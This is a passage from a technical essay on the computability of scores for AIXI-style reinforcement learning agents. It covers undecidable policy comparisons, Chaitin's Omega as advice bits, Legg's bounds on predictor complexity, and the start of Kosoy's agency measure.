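Maximising the iterative value can lead to bad choices. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1, after which the environment stops, while another gives 0.01, after which the environment continues forever with zero rewards. If the first reward has a weight of 1/2, the actions should be worth 0.5 and 0.005. But the iterative value of the first action is 0 because its history ends, so an agent that maximises the iterative value chooses the second.

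Dovetailing also fails for the iterative value, because a program that has responded to a thousand presses may stop at the next one, and we would then have to subtract all the reward it had contributed. At no finite stage can we be sure that this reward will count. The earlier table in *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that the extra level of difficulty disappears if the agent has a fixed finite lifetime, because a program then has to keep responding only until the lifetime ends.

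The same difficulty arises if the prior excludes programs that stop. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, construct a reference machine on which the resulting prior is not even limit computable. For each n, one program prints n + 1 ones and a zero, then continues forever only if the answer to the nth question in some hard list is yes. The nth question could be whether program number n responds to every press. The machine runs every other program in two versions, one with its output bits inverted. As a result, the string of n + 1 ones and a zero has the same probability as its inverse if the answer is no, and a probability higher by 2^(−n−2) if the answer is yes. Converging guesses for the two probabilities would therefore settle every question on the list, which is impossible.

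Renormalising the prior sacrifices less computability. The renormalised prior is limit computable on every machine but lower semicomputable on none. Its probabilities for all strings of a given length add up to 1, so if it were lower semicomputable, lower bounds on the other strings' probabilities would give an upper bound on each one. The prior would then be computable, which the adversarial sequence shows is impossible.

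The upper limits in the table hold for every reference machine. Three of the hardness results have proofs that need a specially built machine: that ε-optimal policies can be as hard as the halting problem, that the prior without stopping programs is not limit computable, and that a nearly optimal policy under the iterative value may not be limit computable. Leike and Hutter leave open whether the result about the prior holds on all machines. These problems might be easier on a machine chosen for ordinary reasons, although nobody has proved that they are.

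### Other utility functions

The dovetailing procedure requires few assumptions about the utility function. Wyeth and Hutter define the worst-case score with the Choquet integral. They prove that this score is lower semicomputable if the utility function is nonnegative, continuous and lower semicomputable, and if the policy and environment together generate histories with lower semicomputable probabilities.

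For each finite history the programs have produced, the approximation uses the lowest utility any continuation could have. As histories get longer, fewer continuations remain possible, so this lowest utility never decreases. The lower bounds on the histories' probabilities never decrease either. Continuity ensures that the approximation converges to the worst-case score. The maximal score is also lower semicomputable, because a program can dovetail over policies as well as environments and keep the highest lower bound found so far.

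If stopping means death, what can be computed depends on the sign of the rewards. With rewards of −1 and 0, each new response lowers the total or leaves it unchanged, so the dovetailing gives a falling upper bound, but in general no computable lower bound converges to the score. With rewards of both signs, the total can move either way, so the score is in general only limit computable.

Adding a constant to every reward to make them all nonnegative doesn't solve this, because under the death reading it can change which policy scores higher. Under the worst-case reading, adding a constant shifts every score by the same amount, so the utility function can have negative values as long as it has a known lower bound.

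Wyeth and Hutter consider this a surprising advantage of the Choquet integral, but they note that it does not directly improve on the limit computable approximations to AIXI. This is because choosing an action requires comparing values, and we cannot tell from two rising lower bounds which of their limits is higher.

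## Deciding which of two policies scores higher

A comparison of two policies can fail for two reasons. First, scores are real numbers, and no program can always tell whether two real numbers are equal, even if it can compute both to any accuracy. Second, and worse, a program cannot compute scores under the Solomonoff prior to a known accuracy.

### When a program can compute both scores

Suppose for now that the prior is computable, for example because it covers only a short list of environments that always respond. A program can then compute any policy's score to any accuracy. To compare two policies, it computes both scores to within 0.1, then to within 0.01, and so on, until the ranges of possible scores no longer overlap. With the toy machine's three environments, "stay or switch" scores 2/3 and "always A" scores 1/2, so the ranges separate at the second step.

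If the scores are equal, the ranges overlap at every accuracy and the program never stops. *Limitations of Deep Learning for Inverse Problems on Digital Hardware* (2022) gives the general rule that an algorithm can find the larger of two computable numbers if they differ, but that no algorithm can decide whether they are equal.

The proof in *On the Computability of Finding Capacity-Achieving Codes* (Gkekas, Mitsiou and colleagues, 2025) takes any program q and adds up 2^(−k) over every k for which q has halted within k steps. A program can compute this sum to any accuracy, because the terms after the kth add at most 2^(−k). The sum is 0 if q never halts and positive if it does, so anyone who could always tell whether such a sum is 0 could solve the halting problem.

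The same construction works for policies in a single, fully known environment. Suppose action A gives a reward of 1 at step t if q has halted within t steps, and action B never gives a reward. "Always B" scores 0. "Always A" also scores 0 if q never halts, but if q halts at its twentieth step, "always A" scores 2^(−19), or about 0.000002. No algorithm can decide for every q whether these two policies tie.

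Gkekas and colleagues prove that comparing a computable number with a fixed fraction is also undecidable, so deciding whether a policy scores above 1/2 is no easier than deciding which of two policies scores higher. But they show that a program can compute the larger of two computable numbers by taking the larger of their approximations at each accuracy. We can therefore compute the higher of two policies' scores without being able to tell which policy it belongs to.

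Exact comparison fails because its answer can jump when a score moves by an arbitrarily small amount, while a program has read only finitely many digits when it answers. *Admissibly Represented Spaces and Qcb-Spaces* (2020) recommends "finite precision tests" as a substitute. In a version described by Konečný, Park and Thies (2022), in *Extracting efficient exact real number computation from proofs in constructive type theory*, the program chooses a margin and runs two tests in parallel:

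- Is the first score less than the second plus the margin?
- Is the second score less than the first plus the margin?

At least one answer must be yes, and a program can confirm a yes in finite time, so one of the tests always finishes. If the scores are close, both answers are yes and the result depends on which test finishes first, so two correct programs can rank the same policies differently. This does little harm, because if a program picks the worse policy, it is worse by less than the margin. So under a computable prior, someone who can accept a loss of 0.01 can always get an answer.

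### Two policies that encode the halting problem

Under the Solomonoff prior, comparing up to a margin fails as well. The proof below adapts the construction Leike and Hutter used for the machine on which even nearly optimal policies are uncomputable. In their version the observations spell out a number n. Here the agent's own presses do, so that we can choose two policies that are certain to reach the decision. The environment works like this:

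1. The agent spells out n by pressing B n times and then A. These presses earn nothing.
2. If the next press is A ("safe"), the environment pays 1/2 for that press and for every later one.
3. If the next press is B ("gamble"), the environment runs program number n and prints nothing in the meantime. If the program halts, the environment pays 1 for that press and for every later one. If the program never halts, no further reward arrives.

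We now build a reference machine around this environment. If a program begins with 0, the new machine runs the environment. If a program begins with 111, the new machine passes the rest of the program to the ordinary machine. Otherwise it prints nothing. The special environment therefore has weight 1/2 and the ordinary prior has weight 1/8. The new machine is still universal, because it can run any ordinary program once the three bits 111 are added to the front.

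For each n, take two policies that both spell out n, whatever rewards they receive. Then the safe policy presses A and the gamble policy presses B, and both press A forever after. The decision comes at step n + 2, so the remaining discount weight is R = 2^(−(n+2)) + 2^(−(n+3)) + … = 2^(−(n+1)).

| Contribution to the score from step n + 2 on | Safe policy | Gamble policy |
|---|---|---|
| Special environment, if program n halts | R/4 | R/2 |
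| Special environment, if program n never halts | R/4 | 0 |
| Ordinary prior | between 0 and R/8 | between 0 and R/8 |

The two policies act identically up to step n + 1, so they earn the same reward until then. After that, the special environment puts one of them ahead by R/4, and the ordinary prior can reduce this lead by at most R/8. The scores therefore differ by at least R/8, which equals 2^(−(n+4)), or 1/128 for n = 3. The gamble policy scores higher if program n halts, and the safe policy scores higher if it doesn't.

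Suppose a program could compare any two policies up to any margin. We could give it the safe and gamble policies for n with a margin of 2^(−(n+5)). This margin is at most half the gap between their scores, so it would have to name the better policy, and from its answer we could determine whether program n halts. No program can determine this for every n, so no program can compare every pair of policies up to any margin. The scores differ in every pair used here, so this would remain true even if we excluded ties.

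The margin has to shrink as n grows, because a decision at step n + 2 has little effect on a score that counts from the first press. Leike and Hutter can use the fixed margin 1/9 because they rescale the value after each history. For any one fixed margin, a suitable program exists if policies don't randomise and there are finitely many possible observations and rewards. Only the first few presses matter in that case, so a finite table could list which to prefer of any two ways of choosing them. But no single program can produce a correct table for every margin.

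We rigged this machine for the purpose, but an extension of Leike and Hutter's proof that AIXI is uncomputable covers every machine.

Suppose a program could compare any two computable policies up to any margin on some ordinary machine. An agent could use it to choose every action. After each history, the agent would list all plans for the next m actions. It would compare complete policies that lead to this history and differ only in the plan they follow from there, then adopt the winning plan. The margin must be small relative to the prior probability of the history, but the agent can compute a positive lower bound on that probability by dovetailing. By looking further ahead and tightening the margin over time, the agent could make its shortfall from the best achievable value approach zero.

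This agent would be computable, so a program could build the hostile environment from earlier against it. As in the proof about AIXI, the value of continuing would fall almost to zero, while the value of deviating would always be at least w, the environment's prior weight. The agent's shortfall would then stay near or above w instead of approaching zero, so the comparison program cannot exist.

The argument rules out a general method, but some individual comparisons are easy, such as the one between "stay or switch" and "always A" on the toy machine.

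### How hard the comparison is

The arithmetical hierarchy gives a more exact description of the difficulty. Let a_s be the lower bound on π₁'s score after s stages of dovetailing, and b_s the lower bound on π₂'s score. Then

V(π₁) > V(π₂) exactly when some fraction q and some stage s satisfy a_s > q and b_t ≤ q for every stage t.

If π₁ scores higher, some fraction q lies between the two scores, so π₁'s bound a_s exceeds q at some stage s, while π₂'s bound b_t never does at any stage t. Conversely, if such a q exists, π₁ scores above q and π₂ scores at most q. The claim that π₁ scores higher therefore has the form "there is … such that for every …", which defines the class Σ₂, just above the limit computable level. A program can confirm that a_s exceeds q, but it can't confirm that b_t never does by checking each stage, because there are infinitely many.

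"At least as high" is the negation of "strictly lower", so "there is" and "for every" swap places in its definition. π₁ scores at least as high as π₂ if, for every fraction that π₂'s bound passes, there is a stage at which π₁'s bound passes it too. Statements of the form "for every … there is …" make up the class Π₂. Leike and Hutter prove both classifications for any two limit computable quantities, also using a fraction between the two.

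| Task | Computable prior | Solomonoff prior |
|---|---|---|
| Is π₁ strictly higher? | Σ₁: a program can confirm it if true | Σ₂ |
| Is π₁ at least as high? | Π₁: a program can refute it if false | Π₂ |
| Name a policy that is at most ε worse than the other | Computable | Limit computable, but not computable |

A variant of the safe and gamble machine shows that the two upper entries in the last column can't be improved for every machine. The agent spells out n as before, and "safe" now gives a reward of 1 forever. After "gamble", each press gives a reward of 1, but only once program n has printed another symbol. If the program prints forever, the two policies get the same reward in this environment. If it stops printing, the gamble policy gets less.

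The ordinary prior would usually break such a tie, so the machine runs each ordinary program in two versions of equal weight. One version swaps the buttons, but only for the press that follows the first A. The safe policy earns in each version what the gamble policy earns in the other, so the ordinary programs contribute equally to both scores. Leike and Hutter used a similar cancellation for the prior without stopping programs. On this machine, the gamble policy scores at least as high as the safe one exactly when program n prints forever. No procedure can converge to the right answer for every n, even if it may revise its guesses.

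### What the approximation displays

One can run the dovetailing for both policies and, at each step, name the one with the higher bound so far. Suppose the true scores are 0.52 for π₁ and 0.50 for π₂. Once π₁'s bound passes 0.50, the ranking is final, since π₂'s bound can never exceed 0.50. This can happen while π₂'s bound is still at 0.31, because only the better policy's bound has to come close to its limit.

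The viewer can't tell when this moment has come, because the screen doesn't show that π₂'s limit is 0.50. If we could compute in advance a stage at which the ranking of any unequal pair is final, we could run the safe and gamble policies until that stage and read off whether program n halts. No algorithm can decide this for every n, so we can't compute such a stage, and no computable function of n bounds the wait.

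We also can't rely on a one-sided bound for the gap between the two scores. Improving the estimate of π₁'s score raises the estimated gap, while improving the estimate of π₂'s score lowers it. *Singular Linear Differential-Algebraic Equations with Constant Coefficients Necessarily Admit Non-Computable Solutions* (2026) states the general fact that the difference between two lower semicomputable numbers may be neither lower nor upper semicomputable. In that case, no program can approximate the gap with estimates that only rise or only fall.

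If the scores tie, the ranking may never settle. Suppose a reference machine runs every program in two versions of equal weight, one with the buttons exchanged throughout. "Always A" and "always B" then have the same score. The dovetailing might first find a program of weight 1/8 that rewards A, which puts "always A" ahead until the other version has run long enough. In the next pair, of weight 1/64, the version that rewards B might produce its reward first and put "always B" ahead. The lead can keep changing forever, by smaller and smaller amounts. Someone who knows how the machine works can prove the tie in one line, but someone who sees only the running scores can't tell it from a very small difference that has yet to settle.

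As with tied actions, accepting a small loss ε stops the endless changes. If the screen switches only when the other policy's bound is ahead by more than ε, it switches finitely many times and settles on a policy that scores at most ε lower than the other. So comparing two policies to within ε is limit computable.

### Ties and optimal policies

An optimal agent has to compare its actions after every history, and any of these comparisons can be a tie. Leike and Hutter break ties with a fixed ranking of the actions. The agent takes an action if its value is strictly higher than that of every action ranked above it and at least as high as that of every action ranked below it. When the values are limit computable, the strict comparisons are Σ₂ questions and the others are Π₂ questions. A rule that needs both is in Δ₃, one level above the values. An agent that only has to be within ε of optimal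 doesn't need these exact comparisons, so its policy is one level easier to compute.

They also construct an environment in which detecting ties is as hard as any Π₂ question. Random observations first specify n, and the agent then chooses between two buttons. The first gives a reward of 1 forever. The second does so with probability 1 if every check in an infinite list succeeds, and with a lower probability otherwise. An agent that prefers the second button in a tie will press it exactly when all the checks succeed, so its policy encodes the answer to a Π₂ question for each n.

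But an agent that always presses the first button is also optimal there, and its policy is trivial to compute. The hardness comes entirely from the rule for breaking ties. (People also dispute whether a theory of agents should require exactly comparable utilities at all, a question that arises for Vanessa Kosoy's measure of how agent-like a policy is.)

Freedom to break ties in any way doesn't always help. In another environment, the environment again spells out a random n and the agent presses a button. The environment then runs program number n, one step per press, and gives reward 0 in the meantime. If the program halts after printing the letter of the button the agent chose, the reward is 1 from then on; otherwise it stays 0. This environment is computable and never stops.

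An exactly optimal policy must choose correctly for every program that halts after printing "A" or "B", and for the rest it may choose either button. If such a policy were computable, we could write a program that computes the policy's choice for the program's own number, prints the other letter and halts. The policy would choose the wrong button for that program, so no computable policy is exactly optimal in this environment.

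The agent can easily come within 1/1000 of optimal by running program n for ten steps before it chooses. If the program has not halted by then, the agent presses either button. Any reward it misses starts at least ten presses later, when less than 1/1000 of the remaining discount weight is left.

### Undecidable planning without this prior

Questions about the best policy can be undecidable even when the environment is small and fully specified. A *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP) has finitely many states and moves between them partly by chance, and the agent gets only partial information about the current state. *What should be observed for optimal reward in POMDPs?* (2024) describes the policy-existence problem of deciding whether the lowest achievable expected total cost is at or below a given fraction. It credits Madani and colleagues with proving that no algorithm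 solves this problem for every POMDP.

According to *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011), planning for an unlimited number of steps without a discount is undecidable even if the agent observes nothing. *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives* (2013) traces such results to *probabilistic automata*, finite-state machines that change state at random after each input symbol. It adds that whether some policy can reach a goal with at least a given probability remains undecidable even if we allow only policies with finite memory.

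If the probabilities in a POMDP are fractions, we can compare any two finite-memory policies exactly by solving a finite system of linear equations for each policy's probability of reaching the goal. But no algorithm can determine in general whether any of the infinitely many policies meets a target probability. Under the Solomonoff prior, no general method can compare even two policies.

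## Buying accuracy with extra bits of description

No program can compare every pair of policies, but a program can contain facts that no program could compute. For a single pair, one correct bit is enough, because it can record which policy scores higher. We call such true but uncomputable information *advice*. Each advice bit makes a program one bit longer, and the *description-complexity penalty* is the extra length needed to reach a given accuracy.

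Advice for many questions can be much shorter than the list of answers. On the machine built around the safe and gamble policies, the gamble policy for n wins exactly when program number n halts. To decide which policy wins for every n from 1 to 1,000, we only need to store how many of those programs halt, which takes 10 bits, compared with 1,000 bits for the list of answers. We run all 1,000 programs in parallel until that many have halted, and then we know that the others never will.

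### The first bits of Ω

Gregory Chaitin's *halting probability*, written Ω, extends this trick to programs of every length. It is the chance that the reference machine halts when we feed it random bits:

Ω = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over all programs p that halt.

Dovetailing gives rising lower bounds on Ω. Suppose someone tells us that its binary digits begin 0.101, so Ω is at least 5/8 and less than 3/4. The program 0 soon halts and contributes 1/2. Later 1100 and 1110 halt and contribute 1/16 each, bringing the total to 5/8. If 101 is still running at that point, it will run forever, because halting would add 1/8 and bring the total to 3/4. Any other program of up to three bits that is still running will also run forever, because halting would add at least 1/8.

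Once the halted weight reaches the number given by the first m bits of Ω, less than 2^(−m) of weight remains, so no further program of up to m bits can halt. Tadaki (2009), in *Chaitin Ω numbers and halting problems*, credits this fact to Chaitin and proves that the first m bits of Ω settle halting only for programs up to length m plus a constant. Many open problems in mathematics amount to asking whether some program halts. Barmpalias (2017) reports in *Aspects of Chaitin's Omega* that, for one machine, the first 7,780 bits of Ω are enough to settle the Riemann hypothesis.

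Advice much shorter than these bits could not replace them. Suppose a program prints the first m bits of Ω. We can extend it to determine which programs of up to m bits halt, collect their outputs, and print something longer than any of them. No program of up to m bits prints that, so the extended program has more than m bits. The extension adds a constant number of bits, c, so the original program has more than m − c. This is Chaitin's theorem that Ω is incompressible. The constant can be large. *The Limits of Mathematics* proves the bound with c = 9,488 for one concrete machine, so for that machine the bound is trivial when m is 9,488 or less.

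Mathematical proof can't supply the bits indefinitely either. If the theorems that ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, proves about arithmetic are true, then ZFC can determine only finitely many bits of any Ω. Solovay built a universal machine for which it can't determine any. *Computing A Glimpse of Randomness* cites a bound by Chaitin for one machine, under which a theory can determine at most 15,328 bits more than its complexity. Proving many more bits therefore requires assuming more, so axioms work like advice.

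### The bits that people have computed

Calude, Dinneen and Shu nevertheless computed the first 64 bits of the halting probability of a concrete machine. Its programs are lists of simple instructions written in 7-bit characters. They generated every program of up to 84 bits, ran each for up to 100 instructions, and proved that the ones still running would never halt. They found one halting program of 7 bits, one of 14, three of 21 and eight of 28, and the count rose to 2,559,837 at 84 bits. The first four counts appear in binary at the start of the result, 0000001 0000001 0000011 0001000.

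Calude and colleagues had determined which programs of up to 84 bits halt, but this did not give them 84 bits of Ω, because many longer programs together can still change an early digit. They proved that all the longer programs together add less than 2^(−68) to Ω. A carry from that remainder could change the 65th to 68th digits, so only the first 64 are certain. Tadaki shows that some such loss is unavoidable. A complete list of the halting programs of up to n bits gives about n − 2 log₂ n bits of Ω, but in general it does not give n minus a constant.

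Whether the 64 bits belong to a true Ω is disputed. According to a comment by John Tromp in OEIS's *Binary expansion of a Chaitin Omega number Omega_U*, the machine is not universal in the required sense, because each bit of data takes a 7-bit character. Simulating another machine's program then requires about seven times its length, instead of its length plus a constant. Calude and Dinneen, in *Exact Approximations of Omega Numbers*, later repeated the computation on a more compact machine with 4-bit characters and obtained 43 exact bits when the machine reads its data four bits at a time and 40 when it reads them one at a time.

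Neither computation contradicts Chaitin's theorem. *Very Simple Chaitin Machines for Concrete AIT* concludes that the constant c must be at least 64 for the first machine. The method does not scale, because someone has to prove that each program still running never halts.

### Scores are halting probabilities too

Bits of Ω also fix scores. Robert Solovay compared lower semicomputable numbers by how hard they are to approximate. A number α is *Solovay reducible* to β if a program can turn any fraction q below β into a fraction f(q) below α such that

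α − f(q) < c · (β − q)

for some fixed constant c. A good approximation to β then gives one to α whose error is at most c times as large. Solovay proved that every lower semicomputable number is reducible to Ω.

The score V(π) of a computable policy π can be approximated from the bits of Ω, using a helper machine that runs the dovetailing for π. Each time the lower bound on V(π) rises, the helper machine halts on new programs whose total weight equals the rise. The reference machine can run the helper's programs after a translator of b bits, so Ω contains a copy of V(π) shrunk by a factor of 2^b. Once the lower bound on Ω is within 2^(−m) of its true value, the lower bound on V(π) is within 2^(b−m) of its true value. The first k + b bits of Ω therefore give the score to within 2^(−k). The translator has to describe the policy and the utility function, so b is larger when these are complicated.

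The bits of Ω bound the total weight of the halting programs not yet found. Knowing only which programs of up to m bits halt would leave a much larger error. Barmpalias cites Solovay's result that about 2^(n−K(n)) programs of exactly n bits halt, so their total weight is about 2^(−K(n)). A number like n = 2^20 has a very short description, so halting programs about a million bits long still have a noticeable total weight.

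The reduction also works in the other direction. For every program q, some environment runs q and, if q halts, gives a reward of 1 for every press. If adding the same d-bit prefix to each q produces its environment, these environments together contribute exactly 2^(−d) · Ω to the score of any policy. The rest of the score is lower semicomputable. A number is *algorithmically random* if no program substantially shorter than n bits can print its first n binary digits. *Random semicomputable reals revisited* (Bienvenu and Shen, 2011) proves that the sum of two lower semicomputable numbers is algorithmically random if at least one of them is. Every lower semicomputable random number between 0 and 1 is the halting probability of some universal machine, so the score of every computable policy is an Ω number.

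Therefore, no score under the full prior is a fraction, unlike the toy machine's scores of 1/2 and 2/3, and the first k digits of a score cannot be compressed by more than a constant.

Extra computing time is a poor substitute for advice. Barmpalias notes that no computable function speeds up the approximation of Ω by more than a constant factor. For example, there is a constant c such that, for every n, running the dovetailing for 2^n stages instead of n divides the remaining error by at most 2^c. The same is true for any other computable schedule, with its own c. Each such increase in running time can therefore replace at most a fixed number of advice bits.

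Differences between scores behave less uniformly. *Differences of halting probabilities* (2016) studies how small the constant in the reduction can be when both numbers are Ω numbers. Let a_s and b_s again be the lower bounds on the scores of π₁ and π₂ after s stages, and let π₁ be the better policy. According to Barmpalias, the ratio

(V(π₂) − b_s) / (V(π₁) − a_s)

converges, and its limit does not depend on how we approximate the two scores. If the limit is below 1, some program can approximate the gap between the policies from below. If it is above 1, some program can approximate the gap from above. If it is exactly 1, no program can do either. So a one-sided bound on the gap exists in most cases, but someone who sees only the running scores doesn't know which case applies.

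### Choosing the best of finitely many candidates

To use bits of Ω for a single choice, we also have to count the translator's b bits. If we only want a good policy from a finite list of computable candidates, we can store a more specific number. Let V* be the highest score on the list.

1. Write down a, the first k binary digits of V*. Then a ≤ V* < a + 2^(−k).
2. Run the dovetailing for all candidates in parallel.
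3. Accept the first candidate whose lower bound exceeds a − 2^(−k).
4. Act as that candidate would from the first press on.

The search always ends. The best candidate's lower bound converges to V*, which is at least a, so at some stage it exceeds a − 2^(−k). Another candidate may get there first, but a policy's score is never below its lower bound. The accepted policy π therefore satisfies

V(π) > a − 2^(−k) > V* − 2 · 2^(−k) = V* − 2^(1−k).

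So k advice bits give a policy whose score is within 2^(1−k) of the best.

On the toy machine's three environments alone, "always A" scores 1/2, "stay or switch" scores 2/3, and the variant of "stay or switch" that presses B first scores 13/24. In binary, 2/3 is 0.101010…, so for k = 3 we store 0.101, or 5/8, and the threshold is 1/2. If all three environments respond at the same speed, the lower bound for "stay or switch" is 15/32 after two presses and 9/16 after three, so the search accepts it at the third press. "Always A" can never pass the threshold. The variant could pass first if the environments responded at different speeds, and we would then lose 2/3 − 13/24 = 1/8, which is within the guaranteed 1/4.

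The margin of 2^(−k) in step 3 is necessary when V* can equal a exactly, because a lower bound may approach its limit without reaching it. Under the full prior, V* is an Ω number and has infinitely many nonzero digits, so it is always slightly above a. We could then accept the first candidate whose bound exceeds a, with a loss of less than 2^(−k). This saves one bit, but the version with the margin works for any prior whose scores a program can approximate from below.

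The program contains the k digits, descriptions of the candidate list and the utility function, and the search procedure. It must also describe the reference machine, unless it runs on that machine, in which case a constant number of bits is enough. It also needs to include k in a self-delimiting code so that it can locate the end of the digits. A standard code takes about log₂ k + 2 log₂ log₂ k + 1 bits, or about 10 bits for k = 21.

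For a single choice, using Ω takes more bits than using the digits of V*, which are useful for only one candidate list. But the same bits of Ω work for every list and every utility function, with only the translator's length b changing. The search also doesn't need the exact digits of V*, since any number below V* by less than 2^(−k) will do. This matters if we derive the number from Ω, because exact digits can take more bits than an approximation. If V* is very close to 1/2, for example, a tiny error can change its first digits from 0.1000 to 0.0111. Barmpalias reports that n + 2 log₂ n bits of Ω, up to a constant, are enough for the first n digits of any lower semicomputable number, and that n + log₂ n bits are not always enough. An approximation to within 2^(−n) needs only n bits plus a constant.

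### Ten-state machines

Suppose the candidates are all policies that a machine with ten internal states can carry out. At each step the machine receives one of two observations, presses one of two buttons and moves to a new state. For the two-button agent, the observation can be the last reward, with 0 before the first press. A table with 10 · 2 = 20 entries describes the machine. Each entry specifies one of ten next states and one of two buttons, so it has 20 possible values. There are therefore 20^20 tables, or about 10^26, and log₂(20^20) is about 86.4.

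A short program can list all the tables, so the candidate list takes few bits to describe. Suppose a rival policy scores 2^(−20), about a millionth, below the best ten-state machine. To be sure of matching the rival, we need 1 − k = −20, so the search takes 21 advice bits. We could instead skip the search and store the winning table's number in the list, which takes 87 bits.

| Loss must be less than | Advice bits for the search | Advice bits to name the winner |
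|---|---|---|
| 2^(−10), about 0.001 | 11 | 87 |
| 2^(−20), about 0.000001 | 21 | 87 |
| 2^(−50) | 51 | 87 |
| 2^(−86) | 87 | 87 |
| 2^(−100) | 101 | 87 |

So if the gap we care about is below about 2^(−86), naming the winner takes no more bits of description than searching for it, and is exact. This threshold rises if we remove duplicates from the list. Renumbering the nine states other than the starting state doesn't change what the machine does, and there are 9!, or 362,880, ways to renumber them. Without duplicates, the list has only about 2^68 entries, so naming the winner takes about 68 bits, and the search takes fewer bits only for gaps above about 2^(−67).

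The advice shortens the description, but the search is still impractical because there are 10^26 candidates and the wait is too long. According to *Kolmogorov complexity as a language* (2011), the approximation of a random number takes at least as long to get within 2^(−k) of its limit as the slowest halting program of k + O(1) bits takes to halt. Since V* is random, the search has to wait that long for some lower bound to pass the threshold, and this wait grows faster than any computable function of k. Program length doesn't include the wait, so such a search can still bear on an open problem about finite-state policies in Vanessa Kosoy's agency measure.

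### How long a nearly optimal policy has to be

The same search gives short policies that score almost as high as AIXI. For the two-button agent, a policy that acts optimally for the first 21 presses and then always presses A scores at most 2^(−21) below AIXI. A table for those presses needs one entry for every possible sequence of earlier rewards, or 2^21 − 1 entries, which take about two million bits. We can avoid storing this table by using all such tables as the candidate list and searching it with k = 22, which loses less than another 2^(−21). So 22 advice bits, a fixed search program and a few bits to specify the lengths give a policy within 2^(−20) of AIXI's score. In general, coming within ε of the maximum takes about log₂(1/ε) + 2 advice bits.

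On Leike and Hutter's special machine, a policy needs at least about half that many bits. The machine's special environment spells out a program's number with observations drawn from the ordinary prior, and the agent then has to bet on whether that program halts. The number of an m-bit program has about m digits. The ordinary prior includes an environment that tosses fair coins, so each such number comes up with probability at least about 2^(−m). About m presses have passed by then, so the remaining rewards have a weight of about 2^(−m). A wrong bet therefore lowers the policy's score by at least about 2^(−2m), if we ignore constants and logarithmic terms.

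A policy that comes closer than this to the maximum must be right about every program of up to m bits. By the argument behind Chaitin's theorem, its description must contain about m bits. For example, a policy needs at least about 20 bits to come within 2^(−40) of the maximum, and the search provides one with about 42. This lower bound depends on the large weight of the special environment. On an ordinary machine, other environments with more weight could favour the other bet, and the argument would fail.

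### Predictors that learn every simple sequence

In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg proves a lower bound on how complex a predictor must be to learn every computable sequence of complexity up to n, even with unlimited data and computing time. A predictor here is a program that reads the first bits of a sequence and guesses the next one, and it *learns* a sequence if it makes only finitely many mistakes on it. The bound holds on every reference machine, but it concerns prediction rather than policies and does not involve scores.

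His answer is roughly n bits. As in Putnam's argument, for every predictor there is an adversarial sequence on which it gets every bit wrong, and that sequence is at most a constant more complex than the predictor. So a 100-bit predictor fails on some sequence whose complexity is little more than 100 bits, and a predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have at least n bits, minus a constant.

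Legg also shows that about n + 2 log₂ n bits are enough, using a predictor that stores, as advice, the number h of programs of up to n bits that print infinite sequences. To guess bit k + 1, it runs all programs of up to n bits until h of them have each printed k + 1 bits. It then guesses bit k + 1 of the first of these, in a fixed order, that agrees with the data. For large enough k, only the h programs that print infinite sequences ever print that many bits, so from some point on every guess is correct. Simple predictors can still learn some very complex sequences. For example, a predictor that always guesses 0 learns any sequence that is all zeros from some point on, however complex its beginning.

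Sequences that require complex predictors are very slow to compute. Legg proves that one fixed predictor learns every sequence for which some program prints the nth bit within 2^n steps for all large enough n. A single predictor would still be enough if 2^n were replaced with a faster-growing computable function.

Legg's last theorem is that, in any consistent formal system that can express the claim, no predictor can be proved to learn all sequences up to complexity n once n exceeds some level m. If such proofs existed for arbitrarily large n, a short program could search through all proofs, stop at the first one for a given n and print the predictor it is about. The program would need about log₂ n bits to specify n, plus a constant. For large n, it would therefore describe the predictor in far fewer bits than the lower bound of about n allows. Legg estimates that m is around 1,000 for reasonable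 formal systems and machines.

Legg concludes that very powerful computable agents must be complex too, because an agent has to predict the rewards of its actions. This holds if "powerful" means learning every environment up to a given complexity. It does not directly apply to scores, because learning is neither necessary nor sufficient for a high score. A chapter of Legg's later thesis develops these limits further.

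The policy with 22 advice bits, for example, presses A forever after its first 21 presses. If A stands for guessing 0 and B for guessing 1, it never learns 1111…, one of the simplest sequences, although its score is within a millionth of the maximum. Conversely, a predictor that learns every sequence up to complexity 1,000 still learns them all if we change its first 30 guesses to wrong ones, because Legg's definition allows any finite number of mistakes. But those 30 presses account for all but about a billionth of the reward.

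The size of the loss also depends on the complexity of the environment where the predictor fails. A predictor with a complexity of 1,000 bits is certain to fail on some sequence only slightly more complex than itself, but the environment that tests it on that sequence has a weight of only about 2^(−1000). Complex environments are so numerous that their total weight can be substantial, but Legg's argument guarantees failure in only one. For the same reason, his theorem gives no useful upper limit on the score of a simple policy.

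The unprovability result carries over only for upper bounds. If a policy scores above some fraction, a finite run of the dovetailing proves it, however complex the policy is, so policies can be ranked by their proved lower bounds. But a proof that a policy's score lies within some interval of width 2^(−k) gives about k bits of information about an Ω number. Any fixed theory can provide only a limited number of such bits, so it cannot prove a policy's score beyond some accuracy.

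## A worked case: Kosoy's agency measure and small machines

Searching a finite list with a few advice bits is relevant to an open problem about small machines in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (Kosoy, 2023), a programme for a general mathematical theory of agents. The paper proposes a measure of how agent-like a policy is. The open problem is to find how high this measure can be for a policy with n internal states. A commenter suggested that the maximum must be tiny, because a short program could try all the small machines and copy the best one. The discussion that followed was about whether any program can determine which machine is best.

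### Agency as a difference of two lengths

Legg and Hutter's score depends on a given utility function, so a policy that skilfully pursues some other goal may get a low score, although it is clearly an agent. Kosoy wants to recognise agents without knowing their goals in advance, partly for AI alignment, where a system would have to identify its user and infer what that user wants.

For any policy, even a rock's, we can invent a utility function that rewards doing exactly what the policy does, which makes the policy optimal. Armstrong and Mindermann concluded from this kind of reasoning that behaviour alone essentially cannot reveal a utility function. Kosoy disagrees, and the *Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure*, or ADAM, which penalises longer interpretations, is meant to show how behaviour could reveal one.

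Let V(π; U, M) be the score of policy π when U is the utility function and the machine M supplies the prior. Kolmogorov complexity K always refers to one fixed reference machine. The agency of π is

g(π) = sup over all U and M of [ min K(π′) − K(U, M) ],

where the minimum runs over all policies π′ with V(π′; U, M) ≥ V(π; U, M), and "sup" means the largest value, or the limit if no largest value exists. U can be any computable utility function between 0 and 1, and M any universal machine.

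The first term is the length of the simplest policy that scores at least as high as π, even if it behaves differently. It is large when no short program can match π's score. The second term, K(U, M), is the number of bits we need to specify the goal and the prior together.

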